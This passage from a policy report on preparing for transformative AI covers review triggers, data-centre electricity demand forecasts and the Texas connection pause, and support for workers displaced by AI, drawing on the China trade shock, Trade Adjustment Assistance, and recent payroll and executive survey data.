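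Even a trigger for a review needs precise wording. Their trigger based on weeks-long software projects, for example, does not specify how often the AI must succeed. By May 2026, METR's longest time horizon was at least 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate and about three hours at 80 percent. From the same data, one official could conclude that the condition had been met by a wide margin and another that it had not been met at all. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block action. A government could reduce the risk by specifying the test, the success rate, the person who decides and the deadline for the decision. Without a deadline, a review can postpone the choice, as the European Commission's first yearly review of its high-risk list did.

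### The case against preparing too much

A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, a government without safeguards could face serious accidents and misuse. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early will have paid for experts and testing facilities somewhat sooner than it needed to, but they will have been useful in the meantime.

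Sarma and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out several drawbacks. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present problems, and a sufficiently frightening scenario can justify almost any expense. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, so badly designed rules can protect the firms that already lead. Restrictions on open models can concentrate power further, and limits on AI tools can weaken the people who use them for defence. Governments may also overlook the discoveries that researchers never attempted because of a rule, since nobody can count them.

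These objections apply most strongly to measures that restrict what companies and researchers may do, and much less to naming a lead agency, testing models or preparing emergency powers for use only in a crisis. Such preparations are fairly cheap and mostly reversible, although emergency powers need legal limits because a government could abuse them. Strict rules on developing AI are harder to justify from a scenario alone, since they burden companies and researchers immediately, even if the danger never appears.

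## Electricity grids and the demand from data centres

Decisions about electricity supply are more expensive and much harder to reverse than naming a lead agency for AI crises, because power plants and transmission lines can cost billions of dollars and last for decades. If planners build too little for AI, data centres wait for power and prices rise for everyone, but households and other businesses may have to pay for unneeded equipment if planners build too much.

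Data centres also take much less time to build than the equipment that supplies their electricity. The table uses estimates collected in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American consultancy Grid Strategies.

| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Sensors and software that let an existing line carry more power when weather allows | 1 to 3 months |
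| Better wires on an existing line | 1 to 3 years |
| Large data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Power plant, from connection request to operation | About 5 years |
| Large transmission line | 6 to 10 years, or longer if permits are difficult |

A developer that asks for power when it starts building gives one or two years' warning. A transmission line begun on the same day would open four to nine years after the data centre. Regulators have sped up the connection of new generators, which a federal official said in October can now take as little as 375 days (The Vanguard USA, *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*, 2026). But someone still has to build the generator, and makers of gas plants have a backlog of orders. Planners therefore have to start before most of their future customers have committed, and rely on forecasts.

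### From 24 to 166 gigawatts

Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the US energy regulator. It focuses on peak demand, the most electricity that customers use at any one time, because the grid has to be large enough to meet that peak. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Forecast made in | Expected growth in summer peak demand, 2025 to 2030 |
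|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

Forecast growth in electricity demand rose nearly sevenfold in three years. Total demand would rise by a fifth, from 829 to 995 GW, but utilities would have to add power plants and lines at more than six times the recent rate to meet it. American companies built 888 miles of high-capacity lines in 2024, while the Department of Energy says about 5,000 miles a year are needed.

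The jump between 2024 and 2025 is less abrupt than it looks in the table. The 2025 figure includes 16 GW from a plan that one grid operator published after its filing, while the 2024 figure includes only filings. With later updates, the 2024 forecasts came to 127 GW for the five years to 2029, which means much of the increase had already happened.

*How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*, an article by the energy supplier Shipley Energy, still gives the November 2025 total of 166 GW as the most recent figure. In February 2026, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid forecast that demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, almost 70 percent more than it had previously expected.

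### Why the totals may be too high

Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, then build wherever they can connect first, and each utility may know only about its own request. Suppose a company wants one 1 GW data centre and applies to three utilities. If all three count the request in full, their combined forecasts rise by 3 GW. If the company builds one site and draws half the power it asked for, demand rises by 0.5 GW, a sixth of the forecast increase.

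Other requests are speculative. In May 2026, Georgia Power had potential projects totalling more than 68 GW, about four times its record demand. In *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, the clean-energy nonprofit RMI reports that more than 60 GW of that came from projects with no binding commitment. RMI also cites a JP Morgan analysis, which found that over 60 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction in May 2026. Much of that capacity will probably open late, if at all.

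Chip shipments offer a separate check, because a data centre without chips uses hardly any power. The investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the utilities' 90 GW forecast is probably about 25 GW too high, which would bring total growth down to 141 GW. A database of planned projects gives a similar figure of about 60 GW by 2029.

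But TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, and AI companies have greatly increased their spending plans since. The gap between 90 and 65 is good evidence that utilities were counting some projects that will not be built by 2030, but it is much weaker evidence that 65 is correct.

### Why they may be too low

Utilities underestimated growth in peak demand in the only period that can be checked so far. In 2022 they expected it to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but they later estimated that it had grown by 25 GW. That period was easier to forecast because most of the very large requests came afterwards.

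KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026) reports that peak demand at Arizona's two big utilities exceeded their forecasts for the year in the summer of 2026, partly because of data centres, and that their spare capacity fell to about 10 percent. The utilities aim for 15 and 16 percent, to cope with heatwaves and breakdowns. One of them, Arizona Public Service, took about 140 years to reach a peak demand of 9 GW and has sought bids since 2023 for another 8 GW by 2031.

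Shortages have also become expensive in PJM, the grid that serves Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available, through auctions held about three years ahead. The auction for 2028–29 reached its price cap and still secured 6.8 GW less capacity than PJM considers necessary for reliability. PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, customers start paying for data centres before they open and would also pay for some that never open.

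### Five reactors in Washington State

In the 1960s and 1970s, planners in the American Pacific Northwest expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years, as it had for decades. The region had few good sites left for dams, so the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, began building five nuclear reactors. Their estimated cost rose from about $4 billion at first to about $24 billion by 1981.

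Demand grew far more slowly than the planners expected. Electricity prices rose steeply, partly to pay for the reactors, and customers responded by using less. The Supply System cancelled two reactors in January 1982 and soon stopped work on two more, one of them about three-quarters complete. Only one of the five ever produced power; it opened in 1984 and still runs.

Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for the two reactors cancelled in 1982, whether or not they were ever finished. In 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had no authority to make that promise, and the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had backed the debt on the other three reactors. Two of those three also never opened, and Bonneville's customers are still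 paying for them more than 40 years later.

Seattle avoided part of the loss by declining to join the last two reactor projects in 1976, after a study found that saving electricity would be cheaper. The Supply System's other members had relied on a single trend and committed to five large plants at about the same time, none of which could supply electricity until it was finished.

The Northwest's planners were forecasting demand from millions of households and firms, none of which could sign a contract for their future use. Today a few hundred projects cause most of the uncertainty, and a utility can ask each developer to back its request with a financial commitment.

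### Choosing which mistake to risk

Planners can compare such mistakes by regret, the measure that robust decision making uses for plans under deep uncertainty. Suppose a region can build 2, 5 or 10 GW of new supply. In this invented example, each gigawatt costs $2 billion to build, and each gigawatt of unmet demand costs the region $3 billion in higher prices and lost investment. If B is the amount built and D is demand, both in gigawatts, the total cost in billions of dollars is

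2 × B + 3 × (D − B) if demand exceeds supply, and 2 × B if it does not

The table gives the total cost of each plan, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | Low demand (2 GW) | Middle demand (5 GW) | High demand (10 GW) | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 2 GW | 4 (0) | 13 (3) | 28 (8) | 8 |
| Build 5 GW | 10 (6) | 10 (0) | 25 (5) | 6 |
| Build 10 GW | 20 (16) | 20 (10) | 20 (0) | 16 |

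Suppose planners give high demand a 45 percent chance, middle demand 30 percent and low demand 25 percent. If they plan for the likeliest outcome, they will build 10 GW and risk wasting $16 billion, as the Supply System did on a larger scale. Building 5 GW limits the greatest regret to $6 billion. It also has a lower average cost, $16.75 billion against $20 billion, because there is a 55 percent chance that demand will be below the high forecast.

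If each missing gigawatt cost more than $5.2 billion, building 10 GW, rather than the middle plan, would have the smallest maximum regret. People who believe their country must lead in AI assign a very high cost to a shortage, so they can favour building more even when they accept the same demand forecast as everyone else.

*The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, a Volts podcast interview, describes a model of one very large customer joining the grid under dozens of conditions. Everyone else's rates fell by about 6 percent in some cases and rose by about 9 percent in others, depending largely on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the new customer used the power it had asked for, and what the rules made it pay.

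### Making large customers commit

Many utilities now have special rules for very large customers. The table gives four examples as of November 2025, taken from Wilson and colleagues.

| Utility | Applies to | Minimum payment | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW or more at one site | 80% of contracted capacity or of the customer's earlier peak | At least 12 years |
| AEP Ohio | More than 25 MW | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | – |
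| Santee Cooper, South Carolina | 50 MW or more | All of contracted capacity for five years, then less | 15 years |
| Dominion, Virginia (proposed) | 25 MW or more, with steady use | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants | 14 years |

A data centre that contracts for 1,000 MW with an 85 percent minimum has to pay for at least 850 MW, even if it uses only 500. This gives the developer a reason to request only what it will need. These contracts protect other customers for 12 to 15 years, but power lines can last 40 years or more, so those customers still face some risk after the contracts end.

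Deposits discourage speculative requests only if they are large enough. Texas required most large projects to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter its first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW site, which can cost tens of billions of dollars including its chips. Dominion proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, 30 times as much, though with exemptions.

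Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdrew would get back only 20 percent of what remained of its deposit after paying the utility's costs, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). This may keep weak projects from applying, but it also gives those already in the queue less reason to leave.

**Disclosure rules** deal with duplicate requests. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and prove that they control a site. It doesn't cover duplicate requests in other states, such as Ohio. Pennsylvania lets its utility commission see contracts between utilities and large customers, and encourages it to compare them with information from other states.

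**Flexible connections** reduce the need for new grid capacity. A data centre can connect before the grid has enough capacity to supply it at all times if it agrees to cut its use or run on its own generators during the few hours of highest demand. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power plants could supply about 76 GW of new demand if those customers cut 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use. They did not examine whether the transmission lines could carry it, so the real figure is probably lower.

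Building in stages can reduce the greatest regret. Suppose the invented region builds 2 GW now and spends another $1 billion on sites, permits and early equipment orders, then builds the rest once customers sign contracts. If the delay costs $1 billion under middle demand and $3 billion under high demand, the plan costs a total of $5 billion under low demand, $12 billion under middle demand and $24 billion under high demand. Its greatest regret is $4 billion, less than that of any single-stage plan. Staging has this advantage only if the early preparation shortens the second stage. If that stage still took ten years, the delay would cost much more.

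Scenario ranges help planners decide how large each stage might have to be. In May 2024 EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, published four scenarios in which data centres used 4.6 to 9.1 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. That December, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Planners who had tested their plans only against EPRI's range would have missed the higher demand that the laboratory considered plausible seven months later.

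### The Texas pause

In August 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests to connect 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, with data centres making up about 90 percent of the total. The state's peak demand had reached a record 91 GW in July, according to Casper (2026) in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. The data centre requests in Texas alone were almost five times the growth in data centre demand that utilities nationwide expected by 2030.

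On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking to join the grid, and halted new connections until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their financing, owners, power and water use, and effects on neighbours. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, the group study of how much power the grid could deliver to each project. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

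The preliminary work for the group study shows that little of the queue was ready. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results of ERCOT's sorting in September. The last row is S&P Global's (2026) forecast of how much power data centres will actually use.

| Group | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, conditionally accepted | 204 | 66 GW |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 128 GW |
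| Excluded from the group study | 373 | 302 GW |
| Data-centre demand by 2030, as S&P Global forecasts | – | 8 GW |

Even the top tier is eight times as large as S&P Global's forecast. The two figures measure different things, since some of the accepted projects are not data centres and others will open after 2030 or use less than they requested. But a planner could justify far more construction with one figure than with the other.

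The environmental agency ended its half of the pause and resumed normal reviews by 16 November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss the results a week later. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January.

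KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that developers of 95 percent of the projects had responded to the audit by early December, but only six of more than 400 were willing to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT offered to publish each site's county instead of its exact location, but disclosure remains voluntary.

The pause was poorly designed to close the gap in lead times. It also stopped the study that would have shown which lines to build, and officials warned that it might affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, according to Walton (2026) in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*. The grid could have had time to catch up if ERCOT had kept planning lines while data centres waited. The pause also applied equally to speculative projects and to those ready to connect.

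The order may also encourage developers to avoid the grid, since it may not cover sites that generate all their own power. Kern (2026) observes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* that the projects being built tend to have their own power and a definite customer. On-site gas plants shorten the wait for power, but they can add to local pollution, and grid planners may know little about them until their owners want a connection.

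### Whether the tools work

RMI offers early evidence that payment rules remove speculative requests. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW before its new rules took effect in 2025. Afterwards they signed contracts for 5.6 GW, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract. The utility's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third, and Indiana Michigan Power's fell by about half after it introduced similar rules. Both utilities still expect substantial growth, so the rules do not seem to have driven away every serious customer.

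The forecasts became smaller, but nobody will know until 2030 whether they became more accurate. Some developers may have taken the same projects to utilities with weaker rules, which would improve Ohio's forecast without changing the national total. RMI campaigns for clean energy and has reason to welcome lower forecasts, since they weaken the case for new gas plants.

PJM's experience suggests that stricter vetting mainly improves the near-term forecast. PJM now counts a project due within three years only if the developer has a firm commitment, such as a construction contract. Partly for this reason, it lowered its forecast for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6 percent, in January 2026, according to POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook* (2026). At the same time, it raised its forecast of average growth over ten years from 3.1 to 3.6 percent a year. Few developers can sign firm contracts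 for 2035, but a transmission line begun now might not open until then.

ERCOT has the best evidence, because it compared past requests with actual outcomes. Large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and data centres reached only about half the power they had requested. ERCOT now assumes a 180-day delay for projects under contract and counts half their requested power. With these and other adjustments, its 2030 forecast includes 37 percent of the total power customers have requested.

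Even this correction may be too strong. An Arizona utility told KJZZ that data centres can take five to ten years to reach full use, so some of the Texas sites at half power may still be growing. ERCOT plans to update its assumptions as more projects open, but a site that connected in 2024 could still be adding demand in 2034.

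## Supporting workers when jobs disappear quickly

A government that wants to help workers replaced by AI has to prepare without knowing which jobs will go, or when, because employers don't commit in advance to how many people they will replace. The best-measured precedent for such rapid job loss is the surge in Chinese imports after 2000, which eliminated many American factory jobs within about a decade.

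### The China trade shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods Americans bought rose from 2 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). Many economists had expected little harm, because they assumed people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or other parts of the country.

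Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested that assumption by comparing commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They scored each area by the industries it already had. The version in the later work is

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs) × (growth in Chinese imports / size of the US market)

Suppose an area has 10 percent of its jobs in furniture and 5 percent in toys, and Chinese imports grow by 30 percent of the furniture market and 40 percent of the toy market. Its exposure is 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 40, or 5 percentage points. An area that depends on hospitals and hotels has an exposure close to zero.

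Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. To separate the two causes, the economists used the growth in other rich countries' imports from China, which reflects China's growing capacity more than American demand.

In the 2013 study, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over ten years reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points and average weekly wages by about 0.8 percent. Unemployment rose, and more people stopped looking for work.

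*Places versus people* follows workers and areas until 2019. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the difference between a typical area and an area that is more exposed than five out of six areas. The job figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| Measure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
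| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age people in work (percentage points) | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had more than replaced the lost jobs, although most of the rebound came after 2014. The share of people in work still fell because these areas also kept or gained more residents than other areas did. However, chance could explain the 2019 figure in the last row.

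The new jobs mostly went to different people, many of them young adults who had been children in 2000 or immigrants starting their first American job. Most of the growth was in low-paid work. Former factory workers seldom moved away. The share of them working in another area fell by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, whereas standard theory predicted a rise. Their employment rate had mostly recovered by 2019, but many had moved into industries that pay less, and those who started on low wages did worst.

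AEI, an American think tank, points out in a critique that these results compare areas with one another, so they do not give a national total. Cheaper imports also lowered prices for everyone. Even after allowing generously for that benefit, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) concluded in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that average real incomes had probably fallen in a substantial share of areas.

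### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the government approved none of the first 26 applications. No workers qualified until November 1969, seven years after Congress created the programme.

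Workers had to apply as a group and convince the Labor Department that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Approval depended heavily on politics. The department approved 81 percent of claims in 1980 and fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after Ronald Reagan became president. Service workers could not qualify until 2009, eight years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

Those who did qualify could receive substantial help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015*, they could draw unemployment benefit and then a TAA payment of the same amount, for up to 130 weeks in total, usually while training. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead choose wage insurance, which paid half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from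 $60,000 to $45,000 a year would lose $30,000 over those two years and get $10,000 back. Wage insurance excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, which would rule out many white-collar workers.

Few people received any of this help. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, including those who had lost jobs to imports from other countries. At that rate, it would have needed about 15 years to cover 2 million people. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year started training.

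*The China Syndrome* shows the same pattern in dollars. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Total government payments rose by about $58 per resident, of which TAA supplied 23 cents. Disability benefits rose by about $8, so they supported these areas far more than TAA did, even though TAA was designed for them.

### Whether the help worked

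The Labor Department commissioned the best-known evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). It compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income while training that the evaluation estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

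Benjamin Hyman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which uses records of 300,000 workers over 20 years. Some Labor Department investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its case. This allowed Hyman to compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got TAA earned $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in income while training. But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

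Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who choose to retrain may differ from those who do not in ways that records don't capture. The earlier study also stopped after four years and covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work. However, Hyman's result applies only to workers whose approval depended on the investigator, and those with a clear-cut case may have gained more or less.

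Wage insurance also had good results. Hyman and two other economists compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Leibenluft reports that eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they returned to work sooner, and that the scheme brought the government more revenue than it cost.

TAA therefore seems to have helped the people it reached and to have failed mainly because it reached so few. Congress let it lapse anyway. As of September 2026, the Department of Labor had accepted no new petitions since 1 July 2022. *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) counts 6,886 remaining participants in the 2023 fiscal year.

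### AI and employment in 2026

The most detailed American evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million of those firms' employees each month until June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

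Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The ratio is

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

so employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

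The gap for young workers can exist without wider job losses. If people aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of jobs, and two-fifths of those jobs are in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall is about half a percent of all jobs. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

Other studies also find that AI has displaced few workers overall. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records up to 2024 and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Exposure to AI also doesn't reliably predict job losses. Radiologists, for example, are in short supply even though their work is exposed to AI.

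The dispute is mostly about what caused the gap. Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in youth hiring in the United States and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so any decline that started earlier that year must have had another cause.

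Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which interest rates alone would not explain. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it opened before generative AI, and that it is smaller in national surveys. Their estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also became less stable after they corrected their data.

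AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. A more direct test would compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, although adopters may differ in other ways, such as how fast they were already growing.

The gap has grown mainly because employers hire fewer young people, not because they dismiss more. Much of the long decline in manufacturing employment after the China shock happened the same way, as fewer young men without degrees took factory jobs. Young people who were never hired get no help from TAA and most similar programmes, which are for people who lose a job.

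### Help that starts automatically

A government can avoid waiting for new legislation by setting the conditions for aid in law beforehand. American unemployment insurance already works this way. Anyone who loses a job and has a sufficient work history can claim benefits, for up to 26 weeks in most states. A 1970 law created Extended Benefits, which adds weeks when a state's unemployment passes a threshold.

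The law uses two measures of unemployment. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. The total rate is the usual unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is out of work and looking for a job.

| Test | Rate needed | Compared with earlier years | Extra weeks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate over 13 weeks | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the past two years | Up to 13 | Every state |
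| Insured rate over 13 weeks | 6% | No comparison | Up to 13 | States that choose it |
| Total rate over three months | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the past two years | Up to 13 | States that choose it |
| Total rate over three months | 8% | The same | Up to 20 | States that choose it |

Customer service representatives, software developers, accountants and bookkeepers together hold roughly 5 percent of American jobs. Suppose a typical state starts with an insured unemployment rate of 1.2 percent and a total unemployment rate of 4.5 percent, and AI eliminates jobs in these four occupations at a steady pace over one year. Because regular benefits last about half a year, at most half of the people laid off can be claiming them at once. The table shows the highest rates each case could produce, not counting job losses elsewhere in the economy.

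| What happens | Insured rate | Total rate | Do Extended Benefits start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the jobs go, and 40% of those laid off find other work | Below 2.5% | 6.0% | No |
| Half the jobs go, and nobody finds other work | 2.5% | 7.0% | Only where the state uses the total rate |
| All the jobs go, and nobody finds other work | 3.7% | 9.5% | Only where the state uses the total rate |

The test that applies in every state, which is based on the insured unemployment rate, would not trigger extended unemployment benefits even if all four occupations disappeared within a year. The insured rate also stops counting people once their regular benefits run out, which is when they need the extension. The total unemployment rate works better as a trigger, but only a minority of states have permanently adopted it.

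A sudden collapse in employment could raise the insured unemployment rate enough to pass the test, as could further job losses as laid-off workers spent less. States where these occupations are more common would reach the thresholds sooner. But if AI kept unemployment high for long, the extra weeks of benefits would end, because the rate must also exceed those of earlier years. A total unemployment rate that rose to 7 percent and stayed there would no longer do so after about two years.

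Even if unemployment benefits lasted longer, they would replace little of a professional's pay. In 2025 the maximum weekly payment ranged from $235 in Mississippi to more than $1,000 in Washington State, while a software developer on $130,000 a year earns $2,500 a week. Young people who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits.

A trigger based on occupation would better fit job losses concentrated in a few occupations. Benefits could last longer for anyone whose occupation had shrunk nationally by, say, 10 percent in a year. Officials would need reliable monthly figures for each occupation, and people in similar jobs that didn't qualify would complain. Hanson has suggested higher unemployment benefits in local labour markets hit by shocks, which suits factory towns but could miss losses spread thinly across many cities.

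The simplest alternative is to lengthen benefits for everyone who is unemployed for a long time, whatever the reason. Leibenluft favours mainly universal help, partly because it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. Leibenluft's publisher, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, campaigns against inequality, but the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also supports universal help. Having to prove that trade had caused a layoff delayed help and excluded many people, and AI's role in a layoff will often be harder to prove.

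### What governments have put in place

Some measures that could help displaced workers were in force before December 2026, though governments designed few of them for AI.

| Place | Measure | Basis | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employers with 100 or more workers must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Law | 1989 |
| United States | Federal grants for low-income students also cover job training courses of 8 to 15 weeks | Law and budget | July 2026 |
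| New York State | Its layoff notice form asks employers whether automation played a part | Official form | March 2025 |
| UK | The AI and the Future of Work Unit monitors AI's effects on jobs and advises ministers | Government unit | January 2026 |
| Singapore | Lower and middle earners who lose their jobs can get up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work | Funded scheme | April 2025 |
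| Sweden | Experienced workers can study for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay, up to a limit | Law and budget | 2022 |
| European Union | A fund helps pay for retraining when at least 200 workers lose their jobs, whatever the cause | Law and budget | 2021, in its present form |

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work, and using existing funds for rapid retraining. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report every quarter on layoffs caused by AI. The Trump administration has also proposed ending what remains of TAA, including its wage insurance.

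Reporting rules cost little, but they depend on employers' honesty. In the first months of New York's new form, no employer cited automation. A company may have several reasons for cutting staff and little to gain from naming AI. Payroll records like ADP's avoid this problem because they track changes in jobs without requiring employers to explain them. They would also reveal a fall in hiring, which layoff notices cannot.

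Sweden's scheme is the most useful model for fast change, because workers can retrain before they lose their jobs and do not have to prove what threatens those jobs. But it has limited money and staff, and applicants have faced long waits even without mass job losses from AI.

Waiting for visible effects on jobs, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, is reasonable only if help can then reach workers quickly. When Congress raised unemployment benefits in 2020, it gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week because many states' computer systems could not calculate benefits as a share of each person's wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance would also take time to restart. Congress could reopen it with a short bill, but the Labor Department has shut down the online system that gave the public access to the program's petitions, and would have to find enough investigators to decide new cases.

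## How companies plan for and adopt AI

How soon displaced workers need help depends largely on how their employers use AI. Most larger firms now use it in some form, but few executives have seen it change productivity or staff numbers. On average, executives expect only modest changes over the next three years.

### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. In the United States and the UK, recruiters phone executives to confirm their identities, and executives receive no payment for answering, so impostors are much less likely than in most online surveys.

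An average of 69 percent of firms use AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. The executives use AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never use it at work. The table shows their answers about their own firms, with productivity measured as sales per employee.

| Measure | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
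| Executives who see no effect on jobs | Over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Average effect on jobs | About zero | −0.7% |

American executives expect the largest productivity gain from AI, at 2.3 percent, and British executives expect the largest job losses, at 1.4 percent. About two-thirds of the expected reduction in the UK would come from hiring fewer people, not from more departures. American employees who answered the same questions expect AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5 percent.

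These averages could not reflect a forecast of transformative AI, because the highest of the five answers executives could choose was a gain of more than 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 7.5 percent. If every executive had expected productivity to double, the average would still have been 7.5 percent. About 12 percent of executives chose the highest answer for productivity. If they expected a 30 percent gain, the true average forecast would be about 4 percent instead of 1.4 percent. This upper limit did not affect the answers of the 60 percent who expect no effect.

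At the same rate, a gain of 1.4 percent in three years would become about 5 percent in ten. Yotzov and colleagues cite two ten-year estimates for the United States, one lower and one higher. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 percent over the ten years. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16 percent over the decade.

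All three figures are small compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is within the three years the executives' forecasts cover. Both could be right, since the Project's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while the executives' are about the results of using it. But a company whose plan assumes a 1.4 percent gain has not planned for AI that can do all of its white-collar work.

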